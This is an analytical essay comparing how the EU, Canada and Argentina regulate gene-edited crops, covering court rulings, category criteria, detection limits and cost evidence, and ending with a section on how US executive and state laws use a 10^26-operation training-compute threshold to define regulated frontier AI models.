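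5. Releases may be irreversible, so exempting the new methods would conflict with the precautionary principle, under which authorities can act before anyone has proved harm.

Only the older methods therefore kept their exemption, and member states could still regulate those themselves if they respected the free movement of goods.

The ruling is a reasonable interpretation of the directive, but its argument about risk is uneven. Breeders have used random mutagenesis to make herbicide-tolerant crops, so it can also have the same effect as a foreign gene, and the comparison with transgenic plants does little to separate new methods from old. The point about speed is better. If breeders can produce many more new varieties each year, a small chance of trouble per variety adds up, and there's less time to learn from one before the next arrives. But the court was deciding who should bear the burden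 of uncertainty, and it neither had nor claimed to have evidence that an edited plant is more dangerous than a similar one from random mutagenesis.

The ruling dismayed many plant scientists. The blog EU Law Analysis (2018) records reactions such as "catastrophic" and "absurd", and quotes Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who had grown an edited cabbage. Jansson had photographed the cabbage before and after the ruling, and remarked, "It's still the same plant." This is a fair complaint about process-based rules in general, but less fair to the court, which had to apply a process-based directive.

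### When two plants have the same DNA

The authorities also could not fully enforce the ruling through laboratory testing. European law requires a company that wants to sell a GMO to supply a test that identifies it. This works well for a typical transgenic plant, because the junction between the foreign DNA and the plant's own occurs nowhere else. Many transgenic crops also share a few standard pieces of DNA, so a laboratory can screen a shipment for GMOs without knowing which ones it might contain.

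An edited plant may contain no foreign DNA. If the developer discloses the edit, a laboratory can often find it, but finding a missing letter of DNA does not show whether editing removed it. *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis* (2023), by the European Network of GMO Laboratories, gives several reasons. Plant genomes vary a lot, and natural mutation produces the same kinds of changes as editing. Sequence databases don't cover every individual of a species, so a laboratory can't prove that an edit is unique. When breeding and editing produce identical DNA, no analytical method can tell which was used. The network warns that a laboratory's conclusion about such an edit might not stand up in court.

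Imports are harder still, because if the exporting country did not regulate the plant, as with the American button mushroom, European inspectors may not know that an edit exists or where to look for it. The network concludes that inspectors would need other enforcement measures as well as laboratory tests.

A process-based rule is still possible. Free-range eggs can be chemically identical to eggs from caged hens, and inspectors enforce the difference by visiting farms and checking records. But this depends on someone keeping records, and an exporter whose government doesn't require them may have none. A test would also be unlikely to catch a dishonest seller. The detection problem is therefore a good argument that the rule would be hard to enforce, but it has no bearing on whether edited plants are safe.

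### Three gates in the 2026 regulation

In November 2019 the member states' governments asked the European Commission for a study of the new techniques. The study, published in April 2021, found the GMO rules poorly suited to some of the resulting plants, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. After almost three years of negotiation, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (Regulation 2026/1388) on 17 June 2026.

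The regulation creates two categories of NGT plant. Category 1 plants are exempt from almost all of the GMO rules, while category 2 plants remain subject to them with some adjustments. A plant must meet three conditions to qualify for category 1.

The regulation covers only plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool. That pool includes any species the plant can be crossed with, even if the embryo needs laboratory help to survive. Developers may add foreign DNA temporarily, for instance to make the editing tool inside the cell, but none may remain in the finished plant. Transgenic plants stay under the 2001 directive. So do edited animals, microbes and fungi, on the ground that scientists know less about them. Because mushrooms are fungi, the non-browning mushroom that needed no American review would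 still be an ordinary GMO in Europe.

**Equivalence.** The regulation's Annex I sets limits on how far the plant's DNA may differ from what nature or breeding could produce. The basic unit is the nucleotide, a single letter of DNA. For targeted mutagenesis:

- each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides
- a deletion may be of any length
- a protein-coding sequence, the part of a gene that specifies a protein, may have at most three changes

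Cisgenesis has separate conditions because a useful gene from a wild relative may be thousands of letters long. A developer may insert a continuous stretch of DNA from the gene pool, use one to replace some of the plant's own DNA, or invert or move a stretch the plant already has. The result must either be a combination of sequences that already occurs in the gene pool or leave the plant's existing genes uninterrupted. A potato given a blight-resistance gene from a wild potato would pass if the gene landed between two others. If it landed inside an existing gene, the potato would fail unless that combination already existed among plants it could be bred with.

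Finally, there is an overall limit of 20 changes per monoploid genome, or basic set of chromosomes. Many crops have more than two sets. According to the preamble, the limit should be proportionate to the number of sets, which implies 40 changes for a tomato, which has two, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

A plant can't be in category 1 if its developer intended the changes to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. Developers must declare that they intended neither trait, and supply scientific evidence connecting the changes to the traits they did intend. They would find it hard to hide that they intended herbicide tolerance, because a seed company can hardly market that trait without telling farmers about it.

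### Some invented plants

The table takes a few invented plants through the gates. It counts an edit separately in each genome copy where it occurs.

| Plant | Change | Count and limit | Intended trait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, two copies | CRISPR deletes 300 letters from one gene in both copies | 2 of 40 | Firmer fruit | Category 1 |
| Bread wheat, six copies | CRISPR makes one small deletion in each of 20 genes, in all six copies | 120 of 120 | Less gluten | Category 1 |
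| Bread wheat, six copies | As above, but with 21 genes | 126 of 120 | Less gluten | Category 2 |
| Oilseed rape, four copies | CRISPR swaps one letter in two copies of a gene | 2 of 80 | Herbicide tolerance | Category 2 |
| Oilseed rape, four copies | A chemical causes the same swap | No limit | Herbicide tolerance | Exempt under the 2001 directive |

The Commission's 2023 draft allowed 20 changes per plant, however many genome copies it had. If each edited copy counted as a change, a wheat breeder could have edited only three genes in all six copies. The final text doesn't say whether the same edit in six copies counts as six changes or one. A wheat developer could edit 20 genes in all six copies if it counts as six, and 120 if it counts as one. The Commission still has to specify how developers should show that they meet the criteria, and for crops like wheat the method of counting could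 matter more than the number 20.

The rules on crossing can also make a plant's category depend on how it was made, although the criteria are meant to apply to the finished plant. The offspring of category 1 plants remain in category 1 if breeders produce them by conventional methods. Suppose a company has two category 1 tomatoes, each with as many edits as Annex I allows, in different genes. The company could cross them and select a descendant that exceeds the limit but is still in category 1. If it had made all the same edits directly in one plant, that tomato would be in category 2, even if its DNA were identical.

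The two oilseed rape plants matter more because plants like them are commercially realistic. Recital 19, in the preamble, says that careless cultivation of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds or require more herbicide "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the exclusion applies only to NGT plants. Unless their own country has added rules, farmers can grow a herbicide-tolerant variety from conventional random mutagenesis without GMO authorisation. An edited plant with the same DNA letter changed needs authorisation, even though an inspector could not tell the two plants' seeds apart. Canada treats herbicide-tolerant canola, a type of oilseed rape, the same way whichever technique produced it.

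Lawmakers may have had practical reasons for this. They were writing a law about NGTs, and a rule on every herbicide-tolerant crop would have affected varieties that farmers already grow. Editing also makes such crops easier to produce, so there could be many more of them. These reasons explain why lawmakers started with NGTs, but the exclusion is still too narrow because it omits other crops that pose the risk the preamble describes.

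### What category 1 means in practice

A developer who wants to run a field trial applies first to a national authority, which has 30 working days to check the plant against the criteria. Other member states and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and if nobody does, the authority must decide within another 10 working days. The process should take about eleven weeks. If a product has had no European field trial, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) checks it and the Commission decides.

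The GMO rules on risk assessment, authorisation and food labelling don't apply to category 1 plants. The developer must label seed and other planting material "NGT-1", and a public database will list each plant and describe the techniques used. Organic farmers may not use these plants, although accidental traces will not break the organic rules. These remaining rules depend on technique and, like the American labels on bioengineered food, help people choose what to grow or buy.

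Category 2 plants need authorisation, a risk assessment, traceability and GMO labels, and member states may ban their cultivation. The risk assessment can be lighter than for a transgenic plant, and the information required depends on the plant, its trait and experience with similar plants. Companies developing traits such as drought tolerance can get extra advice and, for food and feed, a faster assessment, but herbicide-tolerant plants are not eligible for either.

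The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules, and no plant has yet been through the new procedure. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* sets early 2028 as the target for adopting the detailed rules on category 1 applications. The Commission published a call for evidence on 31 August 2026, with responses due by 28 September.

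### Whether the limits track risk

The main scientific objection is that the number of changes is a poor measure of danger. Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation (BfN) argued in *For a science-based regulation of plants from new genetic techniques* (2024) that the size and number of changes don't allow general conclusions about risk. It objected that the Commission's draft criteria covered only the plant's DNA and left out its traits, which are central to any risk assessment. BfN notes that France's food safety agency, ANSES, took a similar view. Testbiotech (2025), a German group critical of genetic engineering, says that risk depends on where the changes are, how they combine and what they do. It adds that companies use generative AI to design edited plants and could tell it to keep the number of changes low.

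The objection is right about individual plants. One deletion could disable a gene that limits a natural toxin, and it would meet the Annex I criteria whatever its length. Twenty changes in other places might do nothing, yet a twenty-first harmless change could put the plant in category 2.

Most edited plants will probably fall into category 1 under the final law. In a presentation, BfN (2024) examined 148 NGT plants under development. After leaving out 15 transgenic plants and 48 that it could not categorise, it found that 80 of the remaining 85, or 94%, would fall into category 1. It used the 2023 draft, which did not exclude herbicide-tolerant or insecticide-producing plants from that category, so the share under the final law should be somewhat lower.

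The Commission answers that Annex I is meant to identify plants that breeding or nature could have produced, not to measure the risk of each plant. Europeans already grow and eat such plants without a GMO assessment. According to the preamble, the limits reflect the sizes and numbers of mutations reported in the scientific literature. EFSA defended this reasoning in July 2024, when it reviewed the criticism from ANSES. It found that plants with the relevant types and numbers of changes do arise from spontaneous mutation or random mutagenesis, and it identified no additional hazards from the new techniques. EFSA did see a possible new hazard in plants whose developers had rearranged pieces of genes into combinations that don't occur in the gene pool, and lawmakers followed its advice by excluding those plants from category 1.

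This is a good answer to the claim that editing is dangerous in itself, but "breeding could have produced it" also covers plants that breeding is very unlikely to produce. Suppose a chemical treatment changes any given letter of DNA in one plant out of 100,000. A particular pair of changes would occur together in about one plant in 10 billion, and a particular set of twenty essentially never would. A breeder could look for the changes one at a time and combine them by crossing, but this might take decades. The literature shows that plants with twenty mutations are common, but not that plants with twenty *chosen* mutations are. A developer chooses mutations for their combined effect, which may well be larger than that of random ones.

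Still, a large effect isn't necessarily harmful, and conventional breeders also aim for large effects. Critics would need to show that category 1 plants are likely to be riskier than the new conventional varieties that reach farmers every year. So far they have mostly shown that such plants *could* be risky, which is true of conventional varieties too. If that possibility justifies an assessment, it seems to justify one for any plant with a sufficiently new trait, however it was made.

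The European Commission also sometimes overstates its case. On its *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* page, it promises that NGT plants will reach the market only when they are "as safe as their conventional counterparts". Nobody will check this for each category 1 plant, since the regulation's preamble states that verification involves no risk assessment. The promise relies on the general argument for equivalence and on ordinary food and seed law. That law provides some protection, because a food with a significantly changed composition needs a safety assessment as a "novel food", and authorities can take emergency measures against any dangerous food.

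Consumer groups also complain that shoppers will not be able to tell which foods come from category 1 plants, because only seed and other planting material carries the label. A food label would be hard to enforce with laboratory tests, for the reasons the GMO laboratories gave. But the law already requires companies to track these plants as far as the farm, and organic producers must keep them out of their supply chains. Lawmakers could have extended that tracking to food if they had thought the benefit worth the cost.

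The Commission can amend the numbers in Annex I as science advances, as it can the compute threshold in the EU AI Act. Before amending Annex I, it must publish a report showing that the criteria no longer match what nature or breeding can produce, and plants that meet any new criteria must still be similar to conventional ones in potential risk. The power to amend should make the criteria easier to update than the 1990 definition of a GMO, which is still in force. But evidence that small edits can cause harm may not be enough to tighten the criteria if breeding could cause the same harm.

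A legal challenge is also possible. Testbiotech (2025) argues that exempting plants on formal criteria, without a risk assessment, would break the Cartagena Protocol, an international treaty on trade in modified organisms. When the Conseil d'État referred the mutagenesis case in 2016, it also asked whether exempting all mutagenesis would violate the precautionary principle in the EU's treaties. The Court of Justice did not need to answer, because it had already decided that the directive contained no such exemption. The 2026 regulation exempts many plants made by the newer methods, so the court may eventually have to decide how much evidence lawmakers need for such an exemption.

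## Canada and Argentina, where the rules depend on how new the plant is

Canadian law covers plants with sufficiently new traits, even if breeders produced them by ordinary crossing. Argentina also considers whether a plant is new, but it looks at DNA instead of traits and only considers plants made with modern biotechnology. Both countries are large crop exporters and have grown transgenic varieties since the 1990s.

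### Plants with novel traits

The Canadian rule is in Part V of the Seeds Regulations, which came into force in 1996. In the text published by Justice Canada, a novel trait is one that somebody has intentionally selected, created or introduced through a specific genetic change. It must also not be "substantially equivalent", in its use and safety, to a trait of the same species already grown in Canada. The regulations list five things to consider when judging this:

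- whether the plant could become a weed
- whether its genes could spread to other plants
- whether it could become a plant pest
- how it affects other species
- how it affects biodiversity

Novelty is therefore relative to a species and a country. Tolerance of a particular weedkiller might be familiar in Canadian maize but novel in Canadian wheat. Even a trait that nobody has seen before is not novel in law if it makes no difference to use or safety.

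Developers decide whether a plant is novel, although they can ask the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) for a ruling. If it is novel, they need the agency's authorisation to release it. *Assessment Criteria for Determining Environmental Safety of Plants with Novel Traits* (1994), a CFIA directive last revised in May 2026, requires applications to describe the plant's origin, any new genes and what they produce, how the plant differs from a similar unmodified one, and its likely effects on the environment. The data, which often come from field trials, should be good enough for a peer-reviewed journal. The agency can waive any requirement that the developer shows to be irrelevant.

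The developer has to show that the plant is as safe for the Canadian environment as its existing counterparts. The agency can then authorise it, with or without conditions, or refuse. If people or livestock are likely to eat the plant, the agency waits until the food and feed reviewers are ready to clear it, so that farmers aren't allowed to sow a crop that can't legally be sold as food.

By 2023 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency had authorised more than 120 plants, according to its explanation of that year's new guidance (CFIA, 2023). It had assessed over 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, including more than 25 that breeders had developed by conventional methods. American and European regulators would generally have had no reason to look at the conventionally bred ones.

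### What changed in 2022 and 2023

Gene editing made the question of novelty more pressing, because breeders expected to produce many small changes quickly and wanted to know in advance which ones needed a review. Health Canada, which handles food safety under separate "novel food" rules, issued new guidance in 2022. A food from a new plant variety now needs an assessment if the genetic change does one of these things:

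- inserts foreign DNA
- makes one of the plant's own proteins more like a known allergen or toxin
- raises an existing allergen, toxin or similar substance above its normal range
- alters the plant's key nutrients or how the body uses them
- changes how people use the plant as food

Foods from other edited plants can go on sale without an assessment. This policy was only an interpretation of the existing regulations, but the Food and Drug Law Institute's article *Gene Edited Plants Get Lighter Regulatory Touch in New Health Canada* (2022) notes that Health Canada also planned to amend the regulations to match.

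The CFIA followed in May 2023 with guidance on environmental release. The agency concluded that editing poses no inherent risk that would justify assessing every edited plant. Plants always need authorisation if they contain foreign DNA or have a new, commercially viable tolerance to a herbicide. Breeders must still notify the agency of any other trait that could do significant environmental harm. The guidance covers only familiar cultivated species, so anyone editing a forest tree or an entirely new crop must contact the agency.

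The rule on foreign DNA does not fit well with Canada's claim to regulate traits. The rule is product-based, because a laboratory can find foreign DNA in the finished plant, but the DNA is not a trait and mostly shows which technique the developer used. The makers of the non-browning apple, which needed a long review in the United States, silenced its browning genes by inserting DNA. If that DNA counted as foreign, the apple would always need authorisation in Canada, while an apple with the same genes switched off by a small edit probably would not. The agency justifies the rule by its 25 years of experience assessing plants with foreign DNA, but that experience could just as well support exempting some of them.

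The herbicide rule is closer to the original idea because it applies however the breeder made the plant, and the agency bases it on the risks of resistant weeds and of tolerance spreading to related plants.

Developers now have lighter duties under the herbicide rule, though. In 2023 the agency said it authorised herbicide-tolerant plants on condition that the developer had a plan for managing the tolerance. The 2026 directive no longer routinely requires developers to submit one, although the agency can request it if the plant is unusually weedy or could pass its genes to troublesome relatives. If a herbicide-tolerant plant has no foreign DNA and the agency already has a reference document on its species, the review should take no more than 60 days.

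### Argentina's question about DNA

On 12 May 2015, Argentina adopted a procedure for deciding when a crop made with newer breeding techniques falls outside its GMO rules (Secretaría de Alimentos y Bioeconomía, 2019). It was the first country to do so. The procedure relies on the Cartagena Protocol's definition of a GMO as an organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology, according to a factsheet from Spain's agriculture ministry (MAPA, 2022).

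That definition has a process-based part and a product-based part, and a plant is a GMO only if it satisfies both. Chemical mutagenesis isn't modern biotechnology, so plants made that way are never GMOs in Argentina. CRISPR counts as modern biotechnology, so an edited plant's status depends on whether its genetic combination is new. *Genomic Editing* (Goberna, Whelan and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 version of the test, under which a new combination meant the stable insertion of one or more genes or DNA sequences from a defined genetic construct. A deletion therefore didn't count as a new combination, regardless of its effect on the plant.

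"New" means something different in Argentina than in Canada. An edited plant could have a trait no farmer has seen and still be conventional in Argentina, while a transgenic plant with a familiar trait is a GMO. The Argentine test can also be stricter than the European criteria for edited plants. A potato that received a resistance gene from a wild potato as part of a construct would apparently have been a GMO under the 2021 definition, but could qualify for category 1 in the EU.

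The most distinctive part of the procedure is that developers can use it before the plant exists:

1. The developer submits a form describing the plant, which can be a finished product or only a design.
2. Officials and the national advisory commission on agricultural biotechnology, CONABIA, check whether it has a new combination of genetic material. Under the 2021 rules they had 80 working days to reply.
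3. If the form described a design, the developer submits a second one when the plant is finished, to confirm that the changes are the ones described.
4. A plant with no new combination goes through the ordinary rules for conventional varieties. Any other plant goes through the GMO rules.

A small company can therefore learn its likely regulatory costs before it spends most of its money, and show investors the answer. Argentina extended the procedure to animals and microbes in 2019. Brazil, Chile, Paraguay, Colombia and several other countries have adopted similar rules.

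The current version is Secretaría de Agricultura, Ganadería y Pesca's *Resolución 24/2026* (2026), dated 12 March. It keeps the consultation but excludes organisms that are clearly GMOs, which go straight to a full evaluation. It also makes everything in a consultation confidential, including the conclusion. This protects developers from competitors, but a foreign buyer can't look up which Argentine crops the government has examined and classed as conventional. By contrast, the EU will have a public database of its category 1 plants, and Health Canada publishes a list of non-novel products of plant breeding for food use.

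### The same canola under four sets of rules

A company that wants to sell herbicide-tolerant canola could change one letter of the plant's DNA, by chemical mutagenesis or gene editing, or insert a bacterial gene. The table covers the case where the tolerance is new to Canadian canola and the edited plant has no foreign DNA left in it. "Reviewed" means that it gets a safety review specific to that kind of plant, beyond the ordinary registration of seed varieties.

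| Method | Canada | Argentina | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutagenesis | Reviewed, because the herbicide tolerance is new | Not reviewed, because the method isn't modern biotechnology | Not reviewed, because the method isn't genetic engineering | Not reviewed as a GMO, because older mutagenesis is exempt, though member states may add rules |
| Gene editing | Reviewed, because the herbicide tolerance is new | Status consultation only, because there is no new combination of genetic material | No USDA review, because it contains no plant-pest DNA | Reviewed as a GMO, and from July 2028 as a category 2 plant because of the intended tolerance |
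| Transgenic modification | Reviewed, because it has foreign DNA and a new tolerance | Reviewed as a GMO, because of the inserted gene | USDA review if the developer used a plant pest such as *Agrobacterium*, otherwise none | Reviewed as a GMO, because transgenic plants always are |

In the United States the FDA would also offer a voluntary food-safety consultation. Canada is the only one of the four to review all three plants. Reviewing all three makes sense if the worry is resistant weeds, because a farmer would spray all three fields with the same chemical.

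Canadian experience with canola supports this. In 1998 a farmer in northern Alberta found canola plants growing as weeds that survived several herbicides. The weed scientist Linda Hall and colleagues reported in 2000 that pollen moving between neighbouring varieties had produced plants tolerant to three. Two of the traits were transgenic, but the third came from mutagenesis, so rules that applied only to genetic engineering would have missed part of the problem. (Canada had reviewed the varieties and the weeds appeared anyway, so a review is no guarantee either.)

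The order in which the plants reach the agency also matters in Canada. If the agency has already authorised the chemically produced canola, that authorisation covers any other canola with the same mutation, including the edited one, provided the new plant has no further novel traits and expresses the tolerance to a similar degree. A developer who repeats an authorised genetic insertion in the same species has to notify the agency.

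### Cost, delay and who develops the crops

Supporters of the Argentine approach say it has let smaller organisations into a business that multinationals dominate. The main evidence comes from *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020), which compared Argentina's approvals of GMOs since 1996 with its decisions since the 2015 rule on products of newer techniques, mostly gene editing.

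Only multinationals got GMOs approved in the first two decades. Four companies accounted for most approvals, and one for 40%. Argentine research institutes and small or medium-sized companies developed about half of the newer products, and foreign companies of similar size developed most of the rest. The newer products had more varied traits and included animals, while the approved GMOs were mostly soybean, maize and cotton that tolerated herbicides or resisted insects.

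Goberna and colleagues report similar results for a slightly longer period, 2015 to 2021. Argentina received 35 consultations in those years, and 66% came from local developers, whereas 95% of its GMOs came from abroad. One local product is a potato that a public institute edited to brown less, by changing a gene for the same enzyme that was targeted in the American apple and mushroom.

These striking differences don't show how much of the change is due to regulation. Whelan and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and it compares two technologies as well as two sets of rules. CRISPR is cheap and widely available, so small laboratories might have taken it up under stricter rules too. The comparison also leaves out the few newer products that Argentina classed as GMOs. Two of the three researchers worked for the government's biotechnology directorate, and all four who wrote the later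 paper worked for its successor, so they were evaluating their own employer's policy.

Comparing speeds is also a problem because 21 of the 35 consultations (60%) concerned products that were still hypothetical, and some of those will never work. Whelan and colleagues argue that an approved GMO and an edited plant classed as conventional are equally close to market, because each needs only ordinary registration. That's reasonable only for finished plants. It would be more informative to compare how many edited crops small developers sell in Argentina and in a country that regulates them as GMOs.

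The evidence on cost comes mainly from industry. Phillips McDougall's estimate of $35 million in regulatory costs came from a survey of six large companies. The consultancy AgbioInvestor repeated the survey in 2022 for CropLife International, a trade association. AgbioInvestor estimated that a new transgenic trait cost $115 million on average, including about $43 million in regulatory costs, and took 16.5 years to go from discovery to sale. A 2007 academic study by Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated much lower regulatory costs for a new maize trait, roughly $6 million to $15 million.

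The industry surveys cover a few large firms developing traits for worldwide sale, and the firms reported their own costs. A careful company would also do some of the testing anyway. But even the lowest figure is more than most public institutes could spend on one vegetable, so avoiding the GMO process plausibly helps small developers a great deal.

An exemption in one country removes only part of the regulatory burden, because exporters also need approval from their customers' governments. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant transgenic wheat from the local company Bioceres in October 2020, but allowed sales only if Brazil, its main wheat customer, agreed to import it. Farmers could not grow it commercially until 2022.

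### Objections to a novelty trigger

Plant breeders have complained for years that "novel" is too vague. Deciding when a plant is no longer "substantially equivalent" takes judgement, and two competent breeders could disagree about a wheat that resists one more disease. The CFIA has published worked examples, including one about a wheat that gained a gene for resistance to an insect pest through an ordinary cross with another wheat.

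In Seed World's *When is a Novel Food Novel?* (2021), Jennifer Hubert of CropLife Canada, a trade group, said the ambiguity became worse with gene editing. She also said Canada had reviewed 20% more products before sale than any other country. That figure fits the complaint that the trigger is too broad, but a country that reviews conventionally bred plants will have a higher count even if every review is worthwhile.

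Vagueness is also a problem for people who want more oversight, because the developer makes the first decision and has a financial interest in the answer. Critics have accused Health Canada of letting companies decide for themselves whether the rules apply. In its *Response to concerns about the new guidance on Novel Food Regulations*, Health Canada says that companies always had this responsibility and that it encourages them to ask for a ruling. Both points are true, but neither would help if a company wrongly decided that its plant was not novel and didn't ask. The 2022 and 2023 guidance reduced the vagueness by adding clear tests, such as whether the plant contains foreign DNA, but it also moved the rules away from traits.

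Another complaint is that conventional breeders face reviews they would avoid elsewhere. A public wheat breeder with a small budget may well drop a promising trait to avoid the paperwork. This objection is weak for herbicide tolerance, since the risk doesn't depend on the breeding method, but stronger for traits such as disease resistance, which breeders have introduced by crossing for a century with few problems. The CFIA now says it expects conventionally bred plants to be generally equivalent to existing ones, so most shouldn't need a review.

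The more basic objection is that a plant can be new without being dangerous. Health Canada has assessed over 140 foods from plant breeding as novel in about 20 years and found all of them safe, according to its *Proposed new guidance pieces for the Novel Foods Regulation*. This may mean that the novelty test sends too many safe foods to review, which would be a reason to adjust it. Companies may also have abandoned unsafe plants early because they knew about the review. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, though it does suggest that the average novel food is not very risky.

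Rules based on novelty can also miss dangers. The first herbicide-tolerant canola was novel, and each later variety with the same trait is less so, but the pressure on weeds to evolve resistance grows with the area that farmers spray. Regulators who follow such rules scrutinize the trait most when it is in only a few fields and the total risk is smallest. This is reasonable if the main purpose is to catch surprises, but harms that build up slowly need monitoring or rules on how farmers use the crop.

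Supporters of novelty triggers can answer much of this criticism by citing *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It recommended that regulators decide which new varieties to test, whatever the breeding method, by considering together how novel the plant's characteristics are, whether they could be hazardous, and how much people or the environment will be exposed to them. A new flower colour in a houseplant is novel but poses little hazard. A new insect-killing protein in maize deserves a closer look because it is novel, potentially hazardous and likely to be in many people's food.

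Canada's definition already covers part of this, because its five criteria are mostly about hazard. It deals less directly with exposure, since a plant can be novel whether farmers are likely to sow ten hectares or a million.

The committee also suggested a way to find unintended changes. Laboratories can now measure thousands of a plant's genes, proteins and other molecules at once and compare them with the range found in existing varieties. A plant would need no further testing if it fell within that range, or if scientists understood its differences and considered them harmless. Regulators would require safety tests if a difference looked potentially harmful or nobody could interpret it. This would make "substantially equivalent" much less vague. But scientists would first need good data on each crop's normal range, which the committee said they mostly lacked, and small breeders would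 need an inexpensive way to take the measurements.

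## Training-compute thresholds in American law

To judge a plant by its traits, regulators need data on what is normal for the crop, and they often don't have it. American officials who wanted to regulate the most capable AI models in 2023 were in a harder position, because there was no agreed way to test a model for dangerous abilities. They chose a process-based rule, with a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. Most American measures on such models since then have used the same threshold.

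| Measure | Which models | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Signed October 2023, rescinded January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, yearly audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
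| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | California's definition | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Based on the California and New York laws | Much as in California, plus yearly independent audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

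### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order defined the models it covered in two ways, which the Institute for Law & AI compares in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The first definition was mostly product-based. A "dual-use foundation model" had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. A company and a regulator could argue for months about whether a model met that definition, so the order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and supplied numbers to use in the meantime.

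The reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations (Federal Register, 2023). The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but never finalised it, so the interim thresholds stayed.

Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, where testers try to make it misbehave. They didn't need permission to train or release anything. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. This let the government see who was in a position to train a covered model, since such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed,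 or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than general ones and a good one might help somebody design a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), no known model exceeded the general threshold at the end of December 2024, although about 20 appeared to exceed 10^25 operations. Companies planning to train models above the general threshold still had to report. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

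### SB 1047 and the governor's question

Meanwhile, California legislators had written SB 1047, a bill that used the same compute threshold but imposed much heavier duties. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly outside audit. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

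The definition changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough that one could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model trained with that much compute on common benchmarks. The Assembly replaced the second test with a cost condition, so the final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

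*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the version with "or" would have covered smaller models as training methods improved, to keep the law from becoming under-inclusive, while the version with "and" would have exempted large models as compute got cheaper, to keep it from becoming over-inclusive. For example, an Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.40 an hour, the same training run would cost less than $100 million, and the final bill would no longer have covered the model, however capable it was.

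From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figures. Critics also disliked that nobody could add other metrics as the technology developed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they feared that the bill would cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities more efficiently.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he wrote that the key question in the debate was whether the threshold should depend on the cost and amount of computation, "or whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He added that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones.

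Measuring a model's risk directly would be better than measuring the computation used to train it. But careful tests are expensive, so somebody has to decide which models get them, and a model can't be tested before it is trained. A compute threshold is one way to deal with these problems, and Newsom's alternative doesn't obviously solve them.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26-operation threshold but sets no minimum training cost for the model. It also leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and new liability for harm. This suggests that he objected to the duties in SB 1047 at least as much as to how it determined which models to cover.

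### California, New York and Illinois

That law was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts.

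Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, describing matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

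The definitions count compute differently for models and companies. If a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the result is a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the start-up doesn't seem to be a frontier developer, because the law requires the developer itself to have used, or intend to use, that much compute. This spares small companies from duties they could hardly perform. It also means a company could cheaply strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model without having to report to California under the act.

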